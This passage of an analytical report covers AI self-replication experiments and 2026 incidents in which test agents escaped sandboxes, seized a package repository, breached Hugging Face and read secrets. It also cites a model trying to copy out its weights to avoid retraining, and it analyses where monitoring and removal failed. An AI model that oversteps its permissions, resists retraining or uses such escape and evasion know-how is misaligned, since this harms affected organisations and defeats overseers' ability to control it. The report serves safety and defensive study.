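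Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the highest success rate, at 70%, followed by DeepSeek-V3 at 50%. Of the 21 model configurations tested, 14 never succeeded. Some of these, such as OpenAI's o4-mini, started new instances in every run but put them in the deployment that was shrinking. Others started far more than they needed. Claude Sonnet 4 went above three instances in 90% of its runs.

The agents already had permission to create deployments, and the process trying to shut them down followed a fixed routine that did not look for new deployments. The results show that an ordinary request to keep a service running can be enough for some models to make copies of it in response to a shutdown. They are not evidence of a wish to survive, because the agents were following instructions. The models were from 2024 and the first half of 2025. Newer ones would probably find a working solution more often, though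 they might also be better at recognising when they should not interfere with a shutdown.

### Breaking in before copying

*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, which the research group Palisade published in May 2026, added the step the Fudan experiment had left out. An agent had to break into another machine, copy a model and its agent software there, and start them. A run counted as a success if the new copy answered questions.

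Palisade tested openly released Qwen models from the Chinese company Alibaba, which could copy their own weights. Claude and GPT models could not do that, because only their developers have the weights, so they had to install a Qwen model instead. These are some of the results, leaving out runs in which the model refused the task:

| Agent | Model it copied | Took full control of the target | Left a working copy |
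|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 100% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 100% | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B | 97% | 81% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Itself | 64% | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | Itself | 81% | 13% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Itself | 58% | 33% |

Getting into the target was the easier part for all of these models. Most failures came afterwards, when the agent had to move very large files and get a model running on an unfamiliar machine. Nearly all of Claude's improvement was in this second part. OpenAI's models improved too, from 0% for GPT-5 to 33% for GPT-5.4. Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* quotes an outside expert, Casanova-Mazet, who considers this trend the new result, and also reports that experts think it is too soon to panic.

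Refusals greatly lowered some of the rates. Qwen3.5-122B refused in 77 of 124 runs, so it left a working copy in only 7% of all runs. But refusals offer little lasting protection with an open model, because anyone who has the weights can train them away. Palisade also found that describing the task differently sometimes avoided them.

The researchers then tested whether copies could make further copies. Qwen3.5-122B's success rate fell from 19% at the first machine to 9% at the second and 6% at the third, although the targets also differed between machines. In a separate demonstration, the smaller Qwen3.6-27B started on a rented machine in Canada and spread to machines in the United States, Finland and India. It copied its own weights each time and took 2 hours and 41 minutes in total, without human help. Palisade stopped the run while the last copy was working and able to continue.

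Spreading across three continents added little difficulty, because distance makes little difference on the internet. The difficult part would have been finding suitable machines, but Palisade did that for the agent and gave it the target's location in its instructions. Each target had a powerful enough graphics processor and one fairly simple weakness, planted deliberately, through which the agent could get login details. None had the monitoring or other protective layers that a company would normally use. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* suggests that finding machines that are reachable, vulnerable and equipped with the right processors is probably the main obstacle to self-replication on the real internet.

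### A worm in a mixed network

A computer worm is a malicious program that copies itself from one machine to another. Past worms could exploit only the weaknesses they were built to exploit, so patching those weaknesses stopped them. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) asked whether a worm directed by a language model could work out a different attack for each machine. They used an openly released model that fits on one graphics processor and tested it on an isolated network of 33 machines, including Linux servers, Windows computers and small connected devices.

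In 15 runs of seven days each, the worm gained elevated access to an average of 23.1 machines and copied itself to 20.4 of them, or 62% of the network. The longest chains of copies reached seven generations. The worm used published notices to exploit three weaknesses that had become public only after the model's training ended. An organisation that takes months to install patches would be badly exposed to such a worm.

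Most of the machines did not need to run a model, however, because the worm's copies on them sent their questions to the few machines that ran one on a suitable graphics processor. The figure of 20.4 therefore counts copies of the worm, not copies of the weights. A worm can spread to machines that could never run its model, but if defenders disconnected the few that do run it, the other copies would be unable to plan anything.

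Guan and colleagues built software to help a small model with this kind of work, whereas Palisade used general-purpose coding agents. The Guan result is therefore better evidence of what a person could deliberately release than of what a model would manage on its own initiative. Guan and colleagues also gave every machine common weaknesses and deliberately left out features that would have hidden the worm. The experiment measured how far the worm could spread in a week, not how long it could survive while people tried to remove it.

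### Television boxes instead of data centres

Palisade's agents and the worm both needed machines with suitable graphics processors. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (October 2026), Zhou and Freeman of Anthropic's Frontier Red Team examined whether a model could use cheap household devices instead. The team studies dangerous abilities in AI models.

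Saxton (2026) reports in *A language model on the computer that runs my lights* that a model with 26 billion parameters, divided among 15 off-brand Android television boxes bought for about $55 each, produced 0.39 tokens (short pieces of text) a second. At that speed, a 500-token answer takes about 21 minutes. According to an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu, *AI安全的漏洞，可能就在你家* (2026), the boxes would need 71 to 150 hours to set up a model on one new device.

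The second test used unfamiliar hardware, which often stops conventional malware. A model with 9 billion parameters got another model running on 8 of the 9 types of hardware it tried. *Claude团队又搞事*, an account of the study by the Chinese technology outlet 量子位, adds that the success rate in such set-ups rose from 45% to as much as 84% when agents passed their notes on to the next generation. In July, OpenAI's agents gained a similar advantage from their message board. This suggests that a population of copies could become better at spreading without any change to the model's weights.

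The last test combined the steps. GLM-5.2, a larger open-weight model, had to spread a model across eight simulated Android devices. It reached all eight in four of five trials and seven in the other. 量子位 reports that the model it spread had only 8 billion parameters. If so, the copies were much less capable than GLM-5.2. Zhou and Freeman found that models with up to 30 billion parameters can do many of the individual steps but make mistakes when combining them, so 8-billion-parameter copies probably could not have continued reliably without GLM-5.2.

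The devices in this test accepted connections without a password, and the researchers had prepared the starting machine. Saxton notes that the study treats its results as an upper bound. Reuters' *AI models may soon self-replicate across smart-home devices, Anthropic warns* (2026) also mentions the lack of security measures.

Zhou and Freeman expect small models to match GLM-5.2's performance by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their historical rate. The forecast extrapolates from a general index of model ability, but Huxiu points out that this index does not translate directly into a success rate for attacks. Even if the forecast is correct, small models could then spread through a simplified network without passwords, but spreading through real homes could take longer.

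Saxton's experiment gives some idea of what can still run on the cheapest hardware. Saxton put a model with 1 billion parameters on the small computer that controls the lights at home and allowed the model to use three devices. The model tried to switch on a garage light that was not one of the three and does not exist.

A network of hijacked boxes would also have little computing power. 量子位 mentions Kimwolf, a criminal botnet that had more than two million devices at its peak. That many devices would be about as useful for running a language model as 40 of Nvidia's H100 processors, which together rent for $100 to $160 an hour at the prices Palisade quotes. Such a network would be valuable to a model mainly because nobody could switch it off at a single point. That supports the fifth premise of the escape argument, that nobody can shut down every copy, but gives very little support to the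 sixth, that the population becomes powerful.

### Small open models and frontier models

The experiments provide much stronger evidence about small open models than about the most capable ones. A copy of an open model can get its weights from a public website, as some of Palisade's agents did without the researchers suggesting it. Qwen3.6-27B runs on one graphics processor that costs $1 to $2 an hour to rent, or roughly $700 to $1,500 a month. Qwen3.5-122B needs two better processors, at about $3,700 to $5,800 a month.

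A frontier model would first have to get its weights past its developer's protections and then find several of the best processors to run them. None of the published experiments had a frontier model copy its own weights to a machine it had broken into.

An agent can copy itself more easily by installing only its agent software elsewhere and continuing to use the model on the developer's computers. The Fudan researchers mostly chose open models because they did not count this as a separate copy. This kind of spread could still do harm, but the developer can stop the original and all its copies together by closing the account or turning off the model.

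A frontier model could also start copies of an open model, as Claude Opus 4.6 did with Qwen in 81% of Palisade's runs. The copies would have Qwen's abilities rather than Claude's. They would also be somewhat out of date, since AISI, citing external data, put the gap between open and proprietary models at four to eight months.

Thickstun's objection that the smartest models need massive data centres holds up fairly well, but it doesn't apply to all models. Palisade and Guan and colleagues each used models that run on one or two processors, and these models could break into weakly defended machines and spread. As models of a given ability become smaller, fewer of the models that could do harm will need massive data centres.

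*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* treats a person deliberately releasing a model as a separate threat from a rogue model escaping, and one with fewer barriers, because the person can choose the model, remove its refusals and provide the first machine.

### What no experiment has joined together

An escaped copy could pay for its computers or steal them. The experiments have tested parts of each route, but none has tested either in full.

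No experiment required a model to earn the money its copies needed. In RepliBench, models could handle cryptocurrency transactions and had some success at persuading simulated people to give them money. Getting and keeping money from real people may be harder, because customers complain and demand refunds, and scam victims call their bank.

None of these experiments required a model that was trying to replicate to pass a real identity check, either. RepliBench used a simple simulated one, and the other experiments gave models their starting computers and let them take the rest without paying. Better image generators may have made a simple photograph check easier to fool since 2025, but companies can also ask for a live video or look for signs of fraud after an account has opened. A human accomplice would solve much of the problem, which is another reason deliberate release is the easier case.

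The most important omission is defenders who respond. A population grows only if each copy makes, on average, more than one new copy before somebody removes it. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, a copy needs more than 1/p attempts. That means six attempts with Qwen3.5-122B's 19% success rate at the first machine, and about 16 with its 6% rate at the third. Palisade's copies took 30 to 60 minutes each to make, so 16 attempts in a row would take 8 to 16 hours if the copy always had a suitable target. Owners who took longer than that to notice would be too slow to prevent growth.

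Copying is much slower on television boxes than on a graphics processor in a company's data centre. If each set-up takes 71 to 150 hours, a group of boxes has to stay infected for three to six days to make even one copy, and longer if some attempts fail. That gives defenders much more time per copy, but the owners of television boxes hardly ever check them, while companies pay attention to their data-centre processors.

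The experiments have also been short. Guan and colleagues ran their worm for seven days at a time, and Palisade's longest chain took less than three hours. Over several months, owners would replace machines, change passwords and install updates, and security companies would learn to recognise the copies. The copies might also adapt, as the improvement from shared notes suggests. It is unclear whether the defenders or the copies would gain more from the extra time, and this is probably the largest gap in the evidence about survival outside.

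Researchers may never fully close this gap. Uuk and colleagues argue that, for the most dangerous abilities, responsible research may be unable to reproduce real conditions closely. A test with real victims, real money and no way to recall the copies would cause the disaster it was meant to study. The lack of such a test is therefore weak evidence that models could not succeed in one.

### Cases outside the laboratory

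These experiments mainly measure what models can do when someone tells them to replicate or gives them a task that is easier if they copy themselves. They provide less evidence about whether a model would try to replicate on its own. AISI wrote in its report on the models of 2025 that there was no evidence yet of models trying to replicate spontaneously. But models have tried to copy their weights under special conditions. Palisade cites an experiment in which researchers trained Claude 3 Opus on documents indicating that it would be retrained to comply with harmful requests. The model tried to copy out its weights in 35% to 80% of trials, compared with 0.5% in a control condition.

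No source discussed here documents a model copying its own weights out of a developer's systems, or a population of copies supporting itself on the internet. Saxton, Zhou and Freeman wrote in October 2026, "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator". But a small, well-hidden population might have gone unnoticed.

Live Science describes a December 2025 study in which scientists linked to Alibaba said that an experimental agent had broken out of its test environment and mined cryptocurrency without permission. Mining turns computing power into money, which is one of the things an escaped copy would need to do. But the agent was not reported to have copied itself, and an agent that mines on its developer's computers doesn't have to pay for the hardware or electricity.

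## How quickly intrusions were noticed and removed

None of the replication experiments included defenders who tried to remove the copies. The 2026 intrusions did, so they provide some evidence about how well defenders do. People lose control of an agent only if they fail to notice what it is doing or fail to remove it, and in these intrusions they were much better at removing agents than at noticing them.

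The table gives two delays for the main cases, with times in UTC. The first lasts until something raises an alarm, such as a monitoring program or a crashed server. The second lasts from then until somebody understands what the alarm means.

| Intrusion | Began | First noticed | By whom or what | Understood | Stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: agents take over the package repository | 26 June | 27 June | Security monitoring tool | 5 July, in part | 5 July, when staff took the repository offline |
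| OpenAI: agents break out again and attack its research systems | 8 July | 19 July, 12:03 | Security monitoring tool | 20 July | From 17:37 on 19 July |
| Hugging Face: OpenAI's agents enter its production systems | 11 July | By 13 July | AI-assisted anomaly detection | By 16 July, but not whose agents they were until 20 July | 13 July |
| AISI: agents target real people online | 25 July | 28 July, morning | General security monitoring | 28 July | Within an hour of the alert |
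| Anthropic: three break-ins during tests | Before the July review | 23–30 July | Review prompted by OpenAI's disclosure | 30 July, revised in September | Over before the review |
| Anthropic: a fourth break-in | Probably by February | August | Staff gathering transcripts for METR | September | Over before anyone looked |

### The June alert at OpenAI

OpenAI had its first warning in May. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal team saw an agent using the message board late that month, and also agents reaching the internet when they were not supposed to.

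On the evening of 26 June, agents made themselves administrators of the package repository. The next day, a security tool detected scanning on OpenAI's research network. Responders traced the scanning to the ExploitGym test and worked out that agents were using the repository to exchange messages and reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff nevertheless advised that nobody needed to stop the run.

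Detection worked fairly well in June. The alarm came about a day after the takeover, and the responders found the right test and server, but they didn't treat this as a reason to stop.

OpenAI's technical report does not explain that decision. Mowshowitz (2026) complains in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* that the report contains none of the OpenAI employees' reasoning. One plausible explanation is that the staff thought the test was going as planned, since a hacking test is supposed to produce activity that looks like hacking.

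Pressure to finish the tests may also have contributed. *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) quotes a New York Times report that two employees had told executives months earlier that models were not being monitored properly during testing. The executives reportedly replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that models could be released on time. This suggests a general attitude at the company, but is not evidence of what the on-call staff were thinking on 27 June.

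The agents kept using the repository so heavily that it stopped working late on 4 July. The next day, responders found an administrator account that no employee had created, along with add-ons that let agents run their own commands. They took the repository offline, kept its storage for the investigation and revoked the agents' credentials. A rebuilt version was running by the early hours of 6 July.

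No one understood that agents controlled the repository until eight days after the first alert, and then only because the agents had crashed it. OpenAI reports that even then, the leaders handling the response did not know about the message board or realise how much the communication between agents mattered. Two other groups in the company had already seen the board.

The leaders therefore treated the problem as a software flaw. They blocked the flaw, reported it to the software's maker and let the tests resume on 7 July. Because the intruders were agents in OpenAI's own tests, restarting the tests brought them back, and agents reached the internet again shortly after midnight on 8 July. The leaders' response would have been reasonable for an ordinary break-in, where fixing the flaw keeps the intruder out.

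*OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) concludes that OpenAI missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI largely accepts this, and writes that in hindsight some of the early signals could have led to a faster response.

### How two companies found they had the same intruder

The alert that led OpenAI to stop the agents came eleven and a half days after they regained internet access. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion into its own systems much sooner. The agents entered its production systems early on Saturday 11 July, and several of its security tools raised signals during the attack. According to noze, however, the company did not prioritise these signals highly enough or connect them at the time.

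Hugging Face says its AI-assisted system for separating real threats from everyday noise eventually connected the signals and exposed the attack. Staff cut the agents' network access on 13 July, about two and a half days after the agents got in. It is unclear how much of that time passed before the first signal, and how much passed between that signal and someone understanding it.

Hugging Face also used AI agents to work out what had happened. The agents went through more than 17,000 recorded actions in hours, which the company says would normally take days.

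Hugging Face could shut the agents out of its systems but could not switch them off, because they were running at OpenAI. It also did not know whose agents they were when it announced the attack on 16 July. It said an AI agent system was responsible but that it did not know which model the system used. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

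At that point, one company had noticed the attack but could not stop the agents, and the other company, which could, was unaware of it. Many of the agents' runs ended on 12 July, for reasons Wijk and colleagues do not know, so the attack had partly died down before Hugging Face cut the agents off. But other agents went on to attack OpenAI's own research systems.

OpenAI's monitoring tool exposed the intrusion at 12:03 on 19 July, when it flagged unusual requests involving the repository's accounts and permissions. Responders began to stop the test runs five and a half hours later, at 17:37. Between those times, agents read the 956 secrets, took over the host machine and, at 17:34, solved one of their test challenges.

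A response time of five and a half hours is slow for these agents, though it would be respectable against many human intruders. At Hugging Face, the agents had gone from access to a single worker to administrative access across several clusters in under 13 hours.

OpenAI still did not connect its alert with Hugging Face. On 20 July, its responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an account on an outside service. They contacted Hugging Face to have the credentials cancelled, and learned that it had already replaced two of them during its own response. Hugging Face's investigators had also found the name of OpenAI's repository server and the same outside account.

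Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, calls this exchange his favourite detail of the story. It is also rather worrying, because OpenAI did not learn what its agents had done until nine days after they entered Hugging Face, and it needed Hugging Face's records to be sure.

### A quick stop at AISI and no alarm at Anthropic

AISI responded fastest once it had an alert. On the morning of 28 July, its security monitoring detected data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The team running the test began reading the agent's records within minutes and soon found the malicious code the agent had proposed to a real project. Within an hour of the alert, AISI had ended every run and isolated the machines.

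The alert came about three days after the behaviour began. UK AISI admits that it had no monitoring designed to watch the test live. Its general monitoring detected the agent because the agent had used a conspicuous route to get around restrictions on GitHub. Someone had publicly challenged the agent's code while the agent was still running, so a stranger may well have become suspicious before AISI did.

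Nothing alerted Anthropic to the break-ins its models had committed. The company monitored some high-risk tests in real time but says it generally reviewed only a sample of the records afterwards. Even the wider review after OpenAI's disclosure missed the break-in by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, a model released in February 2026. If the test took place before the release, the break-in went unnoticed for about six months or more.

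The delays in the table are probably shorter than typical, because the table can't include intrusions that nobody has noticed. OpenAI was still finding cases in September. *OpenAI Says Misaligned Models Breached Third Parties, Notifies Dozens* (2026) reports that the company had notified dozens of outside organisations and had not finished reviewing past activity. The company had also found that agents in its research environment had sent training and test data to outside services.

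These cases also provide little evidence about how quickly people would notice an agent that was trying to hide. The agents at OpenAI crashed a server, and the agent at AISI used a network that security teams watch closely.

### What OpenAI had to remove

In the first hours of 20 July, OpenAI's responders ended six running programs that the models had created on the cluster. They disabled 311 repositories that agents had used to exchange messages and removed 22 administrator accounts that the models had created. They wiped and reinstalled the machines they knew agents had compromised, then started to rebuild the whole cluster, including its database and storage.

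They also blocked ExploitGym from running anywhere in the company. They first cut off all outbound network access from the environment where the tests had run, and eventually removed the package repository from it.

Shutting down the model behind most of the attack took longer. By 23 July, staff had reported that every workload using its family of models was off, and on 25 July the company stopped all training and use of the model and its derivatives. But on 29 July the company found one more version from the family still running, with little traffic.

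Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that this last version was hiding or doing any harm. But for six days, during a company-wide response, OpenAI wrongly thought it had shut down a family of models. The inside argument depends on a company not knowing what is running on its computers, and this case shows that a company can lose track by accident.

### Why removal can fail

Deleting an intruder's accounts is not enough if the intruder can still create more. If OpenAI's staff had deleted all 22 administrator accounts but kept using the signing key that agents had stolen, anyone with the key could have made another account, much as later agents did on 19 July.

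The remedy is to replace the key, so that the server rejects everything signed with the old one. Defenders have to do this for every stolen key and password, so they need to know what the intruder took. That was hard at Hugging Face because the agents had encoded much of the stolen material. noze reports that a simple search of the company's logs found only a quarter of the stolen secrets. Hugging Face replaced the credentials it knew were affected, then began replacing others as a precaution.

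A company can make a stolen password useless within minutes, but it has no control over a file copied to someone else's computer. Stolen weights would therefore matter much more than stolen passwords. Replacing the encryption keys, as OpenAI began to do for its research model, makes the remaining copies safer, but it would not protect a copy that someone had already taken along with the old key.

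Even harmless files can take a long time to remove once agents have put them on outside sites. In September, OpenAI reported that it was removing user images that its agents had posted to hosting sites. AISI needed GitHub's help to remove what its agents had left there.

### Why it seems to have worked this time

Removal seems to have worked at OpenAI mainly because the agents ran only on computers the company controlled. After it ended the test runs, no agent could use the remaining keys and accounts. Rebuilding the cluster also removed footholds that the responders might have missed, and shutting down the model family meant that new agents would not have the same tendencies. In early July, by contrast, OpenAI had rebuilt the repository but relaunched the same tests.

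It also helped that the agents mostly did not resist. OpenAI found little evidence that they had tried to obstruct human reviewers. At Hugging Face, agents had set up programs that restarted themselves on eleven machines, which was closer to resistance. But Hugging Face cut the connection through which the agents sent instructions, then rebuilt the compromised machines.

I would be more confident in this conclusion if an independent investigator had checked the clean-up. The researchers from METR and Redwood did not check it, and the security company CrowdStrike, which helped validate OpenAI's main findings, had been brought in by OpenAI as an adviser. No published account describes agents getting back in after the July clean-up. That is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence than a thorough search by outsiders that found nothing.

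### Changes since the incidents

The companies and AISI have since changed how they run and monitor agents. Most of the changes address a specific failure:

| What went wrong | What has changed |
|---|---|
| Many OpenAI workloads shared one credential, and one secret opened many Hugging Face clusters | OpenAI removed the shared credential from new workloads, and Hugging Face now uses separate credentials for each cluster |
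| Agents reached the internet through a shared service or a configuration mistake | OpenAI is restricting outbound access to approved destinations, Anthropic blocks outbound traffic from its clusters by default, and AISI staff must justify giving a test internet access |
| Nobody was watching most of the tests as they ran | OpenAI has extended its monitoring of models' reasoning to training and tests, Anthropic can block a suspicious action before it takes effect, and AISI is introducing real-time monitoring |
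| OpenAI staff saw an alert and let the run continue | Teams that receive a severe alert must pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm |
| The people who knew about the message board were not the ones leading the response | OpenAI is adding a procedure that sets out which teams must be involved and who can order a pause |
| OpenAI took hours to begin stopping runs on 19 July | It is building tools to halt tests across the company by type of task or agent |
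| Hugging Face did not give its alerts enough priority during a weekend attack | A serious alert now reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week |

The 30-minute rule is probably the most important of OpenAI's changes. It requires someone to justify letting a run continue, whereas in June someone had to justify stopping it. The June responders could not have called the alert a false alarm, because they had already confirmed that the activity was real. If the rule had applied to the alert of 19 July, staff should have paused the test by about 12:33, more than two hours before agents read the 956 secrets.

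OpenAI also says that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible, but the company improved its monitors after studying this incident, so they should be good at recognising it. An earlier alert also might not have been enough on its own, since the June alert came two weeks before the breach and did not prevent it.

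Frequent false alarms could weaken the rule. Suppose a monitor wrongly flags one agent in every 1,000. A test with 20,000 agents would then produce about 20 false alarms, and staff who had dismissed the first 19 might check the next one less carefully. Similarly, reviewers at Anthropic sometimes dismissed correct warnings about flawed training tasks as false positives. Anthropic's new system for tests avoids part of this problem by automatically ending the task and then alerting a person. OpenAI is working on a way to end tests automatically if nobody answers an alert.

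Some of these changes were still plans when the companies announced them in August. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI was also rewriting its main safety document, most of which dated from 2023.

Monitoring that reads a model's reasoning may also become less useful, because OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than its predecessor's. The alerts that led OpenAI and AISI to stop their agents in July came from ordinary security tools that watch accounts and network traffic. These tools don't read reasoning, so they should still work on a model whose reasoning doesn't reveal its plans. But they took eleven and a half days to produce an alert at OpenAI and about three days at AISI.
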